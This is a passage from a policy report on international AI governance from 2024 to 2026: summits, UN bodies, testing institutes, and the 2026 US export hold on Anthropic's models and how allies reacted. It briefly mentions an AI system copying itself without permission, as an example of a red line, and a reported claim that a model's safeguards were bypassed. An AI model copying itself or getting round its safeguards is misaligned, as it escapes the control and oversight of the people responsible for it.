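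Of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 48 took part in none of the seven initiatives. The same was true of 44 of the 54 countries in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. Every country in the group made up of Western Europe and countries such as Australia and Canada took part in at least one.

These numbers depend on which initiatives the advisory body counted. Only G7 members could be party to a G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven. The body also left out UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions, in which nearly every country took part. The count therefore measures exclusion from selective groups, and doesn't show that 118 countries have had no voice in AI diplomacy. Exclusion still mattered, because those groups negotiated the only treaty and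 set up the summits on frontier risk.

The advisory body mainly argued that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, writing that "equity demands that more voices play meaningful roles." A town downstream of a factory has a fair claim to be heard before the factory changes what it puts in the river. Similarly, a hospital in Nairobi may depend on a model built in California, where its patients cannot vote.

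The argument is more convincing if having a say means being heard and having some influence than if it means having a veto. A frontier model may affect people in nearly every country, so if every affected country had a veto, any of 193 governments could block its release, including one that wanted to help its own companies catch up. Countries' stakes also vary by issue. A small state that uses little AI may have as much to fear from a pandemic as a large one, but a weaker claim to influence how banks in other countries should assess loans.

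The advisory body also argued that wide participation would make rules work better by preventing a race to the bottom and helping governments detect incidents and learn from one another. These benefits would give countries that already have influence a self-interested reason to include others, especially where weak safeguards in one country could endanger the rest.

Critics of universal forums say they are slow and produce weak agreements, and there is some evidence for this. UN members agreed to create the Global Dialogue in September 2024, but it first met 22 months later. Both General Assembly resolutions passed partly because they required almost nothing. The think tank Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain its companies when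 it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

But a smaller group would solve neither problem, because the United States would still have the same reason to refuse a binding rule, and China the same reason to refuse inspectors. A selective group can also be slow. The Council of Europe's ministers received preparatory work for its convention in December 2021 and then commissioned the treaty, which had only one ratification nearly five years later.

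The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a fund, and a small UN office to connect existing efforts, but not a world regulator. Its members wrote that the dialogue would not mean "global governance of all aspects of AI". This would leave room for smaller groups to do technical work, as recommended by Kerry and colleagues, who argue for a network of overlapping institutions. A universal forum could then discuss which risks are acceptable while a smaller group worked out how to measure them. But the people who design the measurements also influence which risks get attention.

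### A network to test models

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a technical group, an international network of safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They built on the testing agreement reached at Bletchley and stressed the importance of international coordination in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

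The institutes had practical reasons to work together. Companies sell the same model in many countries, so it would be wasteful for each government to invent its own tests. Two institutes can get different results from the same model if they use different settings or score the answers differently. A developer could then quote the result it preferred, and neither government would know which to believe. A country can also adopt a shared method without giving up control over its own laws.

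The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. Most of the governments that already cooperate closely can compare methods through the network, but China and India are not members, so it provides no formal way to do so with China.

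In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also suit governments that have become wary of the word "safety", although the members did not give that as a reason.

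Governments' stated reasons for cooperating have broadened since 2024, when they cited AI safety science. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, AISI wrote that trust in AI and its adoption both depend on a shared understanding of how systems behave. A government that wants businesses to buy more AI can support that aim even if it doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe. This makes the network easier to keep together, but its members could put more effort into tests that reassure customers than into tests for rare disasters.

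The network finished its first guidance on best practice, written for independent evaluators, in time for the Seoul meeting. The guidance explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and keep proper records. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a weak result reflects the model and not a badly designed test. France's institute has separately advised evaluators with little money or computing power to start by identifying the decision a test will inform.

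The guidance does not require developers to hand over a model, and it doesn't define which results should stop a release. National governments and the companies still make those decisions. The members plan to agree next on how to test AI agents, which are harder to evaluate because they take many steps and use other software.

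## Refusals to sign and the case for national control, 2025 to early 2026

The United States and Britain both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but in February 2025 they refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which was not legally binding. Over the next year, American officials came to reject global governance of AI altogether, citing national sovereignty.

### What the Paris signatories agreed

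France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host and participants from more than 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a joint statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text.

The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI; keeping it open, ethical and safe; encouraging innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market; managing its effects on jobs; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating its governance internationally.

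Frontier risk had almost disappeared from the statement. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They did reaffirm their Global Digital Compact promise to set up a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

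### Why the United States and Britain refused

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained why Britain had not signed. The government agreed with much of the statement, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text avoided "harder questions around national security".

The United States did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, which concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had questioned the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". A later speech in New Delhi by Michael Kratsios, by then director of the White House's science and technology office, makes such an objection plausible. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios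 at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists climate and equity among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said serve as excuses for bureaucracy.

Britain said the declaration did too little, while the United States probably thought it did too much. Some observers doubted the British account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street insisted that the decision "isn't about the US". But the government was trying to stay on good terms with President Trump, who had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and it would have been unlikely to give this as a reason for not signing.

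Security was probably a real concern for Britain, but it can't have been a condition for signing. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it was not simply copying American objections. But a year later in New Delhi, it endorsed a text that had nothing on national security and even less on global governance than the Paris declaration it had refused to sign.

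### Vance's argument

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

Vance began his case against regulation by saying that the most aggressive demands for it often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. He said governments should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the incumbent. The economic reasoning is sound. A mandatory test that costs $5 million would barely affect a company that spends $50 billion a year, but it would take half the money of a start-up with $10 million.

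But governments can write rules that apply only to frontier developers, and start-ups with $10 million do not train frontier models. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Large companies also disagree about regulation. At the UN in September 2025, Meta urged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

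Vance then complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's privacy law cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. These examples come from internet regulation and have little bearing on whether governments should test a model that could help someone build a weapon.

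Vance also warned against buying from authoritarian governments, saying that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize its information infrastructure. He named no country, but his examples of cheap, subsidised exports (security cameras and 5G equipment) suggest China. Kratsios had made a similar appeal in 2020, but his alternative was a partnership of democracies, while Vance offered American technology.

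The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. Sunak had argued in 2023 that even a small chance of catastrophe justified precautions. Vance instead emphasised that regulation could scare off innovators and prevent a new industrial revolution.

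France's president, Emmanuel Macron, replied in his closing address, after Vance had left. DW reported that Macron also wanted to cut red tape but thought people would not trust AI without rules. Kratsios partly agreed a year later, saying that frameworks protecting the public interest were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". By then the two governments disagreed more about who should write the rules for AI than about whether it needs them.

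Vance himself told the summit that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it.

### The UN creates a panel and a dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution established the scientific panel, which summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report, and the Global Dialogue, an annual two-day meeting.

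Neither has power over a government or a company. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), describes the dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" for exchanging good practice and notes that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget.

The United States let the Assembly adopt the resolution by consensus, though it could easily have objected. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American representative demanded a recorded vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text.

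The American position hardened within a month. On 24 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In October, an American delegate repeated the policy to the General Assembly's disarmament committee and called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" (United States, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025).

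China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, disagreed at the Security Council. He wanted international consensus on AI rules and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American export controls. CSIS points out that rules made by consensus would dilute American influence.

### The call for red lines

Two days before Kratsios spoke, more than 200 politicians and scientists had called for nearly the opposite. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" that no one may cross when using or building AI. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the appeal at the General Assembly. Nine other Nobel laureates signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

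A red line could forbid a use of AI, such as mass surveillance or designing biological weapons, or a behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. Developers would have to ensure that their systems never engaged in a forbidden behaviour, even on request. The signatories argued that national laws could not deal with such risks, and wanted strong enforcement by an independent organisation.

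A short list of bans has an advantage over a general system of regulation, because it leaves each government free to regulate schools and banks as it likes. But the signatories only suggested examples and left governments to choose the red lines, which made the appeal easier to sign but postponed the hardest work. Someone would still have to define self-copying precisely enough to test for it, and a government that practises mass surveillance won't readily let inspectors look for it.

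No government took up the demand in the forums that followed. The United States rejected international control. Many other leaders called for urgent cooperation that week, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. But the forum they launched is not allowed to negotiate, so it can't adopt a ban. The secretary-general said its goals were trustworthy systems, compatible national rules and open innovation. The governments that met in New Delhi five months later did not agree on a prohibition either.

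### The vote on the panel's members

In February 2026 the secretary-general asked the General Assembly to appoint the 40 experts he had chosen. This time the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 members did not vote, perhaps only because their delegates were absent.

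The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind", calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Ukraine's reason was much narrower. Its representative supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying this person managed a leading Russian state-owned bank. The official summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention, so the vote count is not evidence that either country shared the American view.

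Supporters had different hopes for the panel. Spain's representative said AI creates an interdependence that requires rules "no State can build by itself". China wanted the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while the EU and 15 other countries stressed scientific independence. Britain urged the experts to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain did not join the United States in voting against the panel, which is some evidence that it was making its own decisions on AI.

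The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might do next. As an objection to the panel itself, it looks exaggerated, because a panel that writes reports can't regulate anything. Camelli and de Mooij, who favour a leading role for the UN, want the dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", with annexes that governments would negotiate and implement. One annex would set a common framework for evaluating frontier models. If governments followed that advice, a forum that started with no negotiating role would lead to a negotiated text within a few years.

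### New Delhi turns to access and use

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in the same month as the panel vote. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the close that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). More countries joined later, and the final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

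The United States and Britain both endorsed it, as did China, Russia, and even open enemies such as Iran and Israel. Comparing it with the Paris statement suggests how this was possible.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| United States and Britain | Refused | Endorsed |
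| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Essential for trust; praise for the earlier summits | Not mentioned, though security is |
| UN panel and dialogue | Promise to start both | Not mentioned |
| Sovereignty | Countries should own their "transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |

The New Delhi Declaration never uses the word "risk" and uses "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note" of projects that others may join, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses that countries can copy. Washington could therefore sign this time, because the declaration no longer contained anything it had objected to.

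Developing countries had good reason to want this turn. A country with no data centres gains little from an agreement about models it can't build or afford, and much more from cheaper computing and trained staff. But the signatories offered few details. Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that they called for wider access without addressing the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a handful of countries and companies. India did well as the host, and Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

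At the summit, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. The second commitment is effectively a safety measure, since such tests could catch dangerous mistranslations, but it does nothing about deliberate misuse. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said delegates had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", yet neither topic appeared in the official outcome.

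### The case for national control

Kratsios defended the American position at length in his New Delhi speech. He said AI governance must serve "particular people, and so it must be local", and dismissed international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination.

Other governments value sovereignty too. Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, stressed it when the Assembly created the panel, and that September a G20 task force affirmed that jurisdictions are entitled to regulate AI. But most of these governments also wanted a UN process. The Americans argued that such a process conflicts with sovereignty, and there are four main reasons to think they might be right.

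One argument for national control is accountability. If voters think their country's AI law is too strict, they can elect people who will change it, but they can't remove a UN official. Another is that countries have different values. Americans tolerate speech that many Europeans would ban, and a common rule on harmful content would force one side to give way.

This argument is strong for schools, hiring and speech, where most of the effects stay within the country that makes the rule, but much weaker when harm crosses borders. By Kratsios's own account, a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. If Washington sets the rules, nobody is accountable to those users abroad. Elected governments can also choose to join a treaty and later leave it, as the Council of Europe's AI convention allows.

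A second worry is that rivals may capture a global body. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence in international organisations. A government could use such influence to weaken rules on surveillance, or to obtain confidential details of a rival's models through inspections. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee reflects the same worry.

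The usual reply is that when a government leaves an international body, the body becomes easier for others to capture. CSIS thinks the American withdrawal has left a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The first Trump administration joined the Global Partnership on AI for the same reason.

But staying does not guarantee influence. The United States voted against the panel and lost by 115 votes. If the General Assembly could bind American companies by majority vote, Washington would have good reason to refuse. Fear of capture is therefore a good reason to limit a global body's powers and choose its experts carefully, but a poor reason to oppose a panel that can only publish reports, because a government can ignore a report it dislikes or publish a better one.

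The third argument is that early international rules may lock in mistakes. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades.

The comparison also supports the other side, because accidents such as Chernobyl caused much of that fear, and better safety rules might have kept nuclear power more popular. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Governments can put an expiry date on a rule, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. The argument for waiting is strong against detailed technical requirements, which may be obsolete within a year, but weak against a duty to report serious incidents, since reports help governments find out which rules they need.

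The last argument is that an agreement puts countries that comply at a disadvantage when others cheat. Suppose two rivals agree to test every frontier model for six months before release. Journalists and courts in one country would expose a company that cheated, while the government of the other could order a secret release without being found out. If it did, the compliant country would fall half a year behind. In the statement rejecting UN control of AI, American officials also complained of "persistent non-compliance by certain states" with arms treaties.

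In that statement, however, they asked every country to hold violators accountable and to "fortify" the system that stops the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than proposing to abandon those treaties. A consistent position on AI would be to demand inspections before accepting limits. Compliance also does not always leave a country behind, since a developer that protects its model weights from theft benefits even if its rivals are careless.

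But nobody can reliably check what a rival is training in a secret data centre. Until inspectors can detect violations, the risk of cheating will remain the best reason to refuse an agreement limiting the most powerful military systems, where a hidden lead could be decisive.

The United States still works with some other countries on AI. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure the supply of chips and counter Chinese AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with partners on some national security threats, but still opposed frameworks from international bodies (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Such partnerships avoid most of the problems of majority votes and hostile members, but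 offer little protection against weakest-link risks.

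## Middle powers and dependence on foreign models, April to June 2026

In the spring of 2026, governments without a leading AI company began to stress a more practical reason for working together. They relied on others for access to the best models and for warnings when a new model was dangerous. In April, a British test showed how useful such a warning could be. In June, the United States cut off foreign access to two new models in a single evening.

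Officials and researchers often call these countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage, through its market, regional influence or regulation, over how companies deploy models and what they must show about those models.

### The Mythos evaluation

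Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a clear advance on earlier models, especially in multi-step simulated attacks.

Other governments had good reason to care, because their banks and hospitals run much of the same software, but few could have done the test themselves. An institute needs skilled testers and a developer willing to give them access, and Britain had both. Some friendly governments felt excluded. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that Project Glasswing, the pre-release review of Mythos, at first admitted only American participants.

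On 28 April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada. "Many other countries are extremely interested in working with us," she said, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this would not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. The plan was modest, and its only dated promise was to publish guidance in July on evaluating models. Britain had its own interest in the plan, because a country whose test results others need has more influence than its share of the world's computing power would give it.

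### From a voluntary order to an export ban

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave American agencies their own chance of early warning by letting developers voluntarily give them access to models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for this access beyond deciding whether a model is covered, and does not mention testing. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help industry find and fix security flaws.

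Although the order had ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department demanded licences ten days later, using its powers over exports.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, both built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that both models now needed a licence for any location outside the United States and for any foreign person inside it. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

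| Model | Who had access from 9 June | During the hold | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | Nobody | Everyone, worldwide, from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cybersecurity partners | Nobody until 26 June, then some American organisations | Anthropic was still arranging access for other partners on 30 June |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

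An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

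If the official was right, foreigners benefited too, since a hospital in Lyon is safer when criminals can't use a powerful hacking tool. But defenders also lost the tool, and no other government had a say. The letter also sorted users by nationality, which makes some sense for keeping a model from foreign spies but much less for stopping criminals, who may be American.

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

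### How allies reacted

DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, threatened not to buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch." Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance rather than Washington. In remarks carried by the Grenada Chronicle, he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would do so "if we just accept this" and fail to diversify.

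In Europe, politicians from nearly every part of the political spectrum called for AI sovereignty, meaning national or European control over models, data and computing power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal of Macron's party, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right among them.

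These politicians wanted Europe to build more. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a more multilateral proposal from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe should race at all. She preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries, and asked whether closing a capability gap of a few percentage points would be worth the expense.

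The hold strengthened an existing demand for technological sovereignty. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had published a plan to achieve this, with a target of €422 billion of investment over a decade. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, compares the hold to that episode. President Obama reassured Americans then that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks the hold similarly "brands allies as adversaries" and will push them towards other suppliers.

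American officials considered selling AI abroad compatible with restricting it. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said officials had been careful with the most advanced models so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The allies could not check whether this caution protected them, because they had not seen the evidence and could no longer use the models.

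### What the G7 agreed

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, before the hold. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they acknowledged that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They agreed to start discussions with the network of testing institutes and the OECD on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. They described the AI they wanted as "secure" and used "safe" only for children's use of the internet. They mentioned human rights only in the part on children and did not mention loss of control.

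G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, while the hold was in force, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a lunch there. The leaders adopted nine joint texts, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, but none on frontier AI. Their statement on economic growth, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has one paragraph on frontier AI, in which they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". In the passage on energy and trade, they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but the statement does not mention the restriction on Anthropic's models.

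The more important talks produced no text. Leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving" in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Afterwards, Macron announced work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). Ministers were to finalise the platform in September.

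Macron wanted to keep these models away from authoritarian regimes, but said the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies." He appealed to shared democratic values in asking the United States for access. American officials had cited the same values in 2020 to justify joining a partnership to counter China's influence.

Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) concluded that leaders had not addressed the need for public guardrails on AI or many countries' wish to control how foreign digital products work on their territory. This fairly describes the texts. The summit may still have helped allies make their case in private. The hold ended 13 days later, but that is weak evidence of private influence, because the official who spoke to Axios had said on the first day that the hold might last only a few weeks.

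### What Pax Silica offers its members

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025, had already addressed access in its declaration. The declaration encourages partnership on frontier models, chips, minerals and energy, and says that, across the full range of AI technology, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It doesn't specify who counts as trusted or what happens if a member withholds access.

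The group held its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, two weeks into the hold. Membership did not guarantee access to Fable 5, since Britain, Japan, South Korea and India were already members and their citizens were locked out like everyone else's. At the summit, Helberg told them that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction."

Members get more from the group in trade. A scheme called Pax Pass is meant to speed AI hardware through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expected to fund three projects with between $1 million and $50 million. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around the summit, bringing the total to 24.

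Thirty-five countries also signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They support "pro-innovation regulation", cross-border investment and wider access to computing power. They say they share the values of entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law. The statement does not mention human rights, safety or risk, and offers no help with testing models or warning of danger.

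The EU joined Pax Silica for the sake of its supply chains and companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reported that France and several other member states had asked whether the group would limit Europe's freedom to set its own export controls. The EU responded with a reservation that joining would not affect those controls, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*.

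Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada, one of the three countries Kendall had named as partners.

### What middle powers could gain by pooling

Warnings are the easiest thing for countries to share, because one good test can serve every country that sees the result. Suppose four countries each want a team of 15 people to test models for cyberattacks, another for biological weapons and a third for loss of control. Working separately, they would need 180 people. If they shared the work and kept two teams on each subject, so that one could check the other, they would need 90. But some results are hard to share. A result that shows how to break a model's safeguards is dangerous to circulate, and a developer may give an institute access to a model only if the institute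 promises not to pass on what it learns.

Governments that pool their purchasing can also get better terms from suppliers. A company can afford to lose one ministry's contract, but not those of a dozen governments. Together, the governments could insist on notice before a company withdraws a model, or on systems that can switch quickly to another supplier. Their buying power influences Washington only indirectly, however, and no contract would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey American law.

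Pooling computing power is a much more ambitious idea. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could together build competitive frontier models. Private firms have begun to combine on a smaller scale. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) covers the deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and notes that the Dutch company ASML led a $2 billion funding round for France's Mistral.

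The sums are a reason to doubt the larger plan. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach the spending of the largest American companies, which it expects to pass $700 billion in 2026. The EU's €422 billion (about $490 billion) comes to $49 billion a year, 7% of the American figure. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where reliability and control matter more than price.

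A common position would require no spending, but it is hard to maintain. Britain asked for its own exemption, and European governments lobbied to count as trusted partners. Each government that gets an exemption has less reason to bargain for the rest. The United States could therefore break up a coalition by exempting its members one at a time, and countries with little to offer would be exempted last.

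### The Dutch chip machines

Some middle powers also control a step in the supply chain that the United States and China can't easily replace. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise to gain this kind of leverage, and gives ASML's chip-printing machines as an example. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) write that these machines could serve as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced chips.

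If the Dutch government had answered the hold by refusing export licences for new chipmaking machines, chip factories would have kept using the ones they had, so American developers would have noticed little for months. Dutch users, by contrast, lost Fable 5 in an evening and had it back in under three weeks. ASML and its customers would have suffered first, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which had no part in the dispute. Other middle powers would then have had fewer chips for their own data centres.

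The Netherlands moved closer to Washington. It had not signed the Pax Silica declaration when the group began, according to *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* (Science|Business). On 23 June, 11 days into the hold, the Dutch foreign ministry announced that the country would join despite disputes over ASML's sales to China (Sterling, 2026, *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute*). There is no public evidence that the Dutch won a concession, though they may have won one privately.

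The machines are therefore more useful in slow negotiations than as a response to a sudden cut-off, for which they are poorly suited. The Netherlands could offer a secure supply of them for many years and ask for guaranteed access to models in return. Making that request with the rest of the EU would be safer, because the United States could punish one small country more easily than all 27 members.

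### Whether a coalition can matter without the two leaders

Even united, middle powers could not order an American or Chinese company to stop training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the United States and China "the primary actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement." An agreement without them would do little about weakest-link risks.

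The boldest response is to put pressure on the two superpowers from outside. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, and that uses trade restrictions to get other countries to join. By a rough count, the EU and India would pass both thresholds together. But they would be threatening to restrict trade with the countries that supply their models and chips. Nolan cites official European figures that the EU relies on non-EU suppliers for more than 80% of its technology. The superpowers could probably withstand a trade dispute for longer than the agreement's members could.

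More modest responses are easier to defend. A coalition can share warnings without US or Chinese agreement, giving banks, for example, more time to fix flaws. It can also set conditions for its own markets, as the EU does for general-purpose models. If the governments of several large markets asked for the same safety evidence, their requests would be harder for developers to ignore and cheaper to meet. However, these conditions do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

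Middle powers might also help the two rivals deal with each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable states can "mediate, certify, and translate" between them. But Beijing would have to trust the certifier, and it may not see Britain as neutral after Kendall stressed the country's close ties to the United States. Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept.

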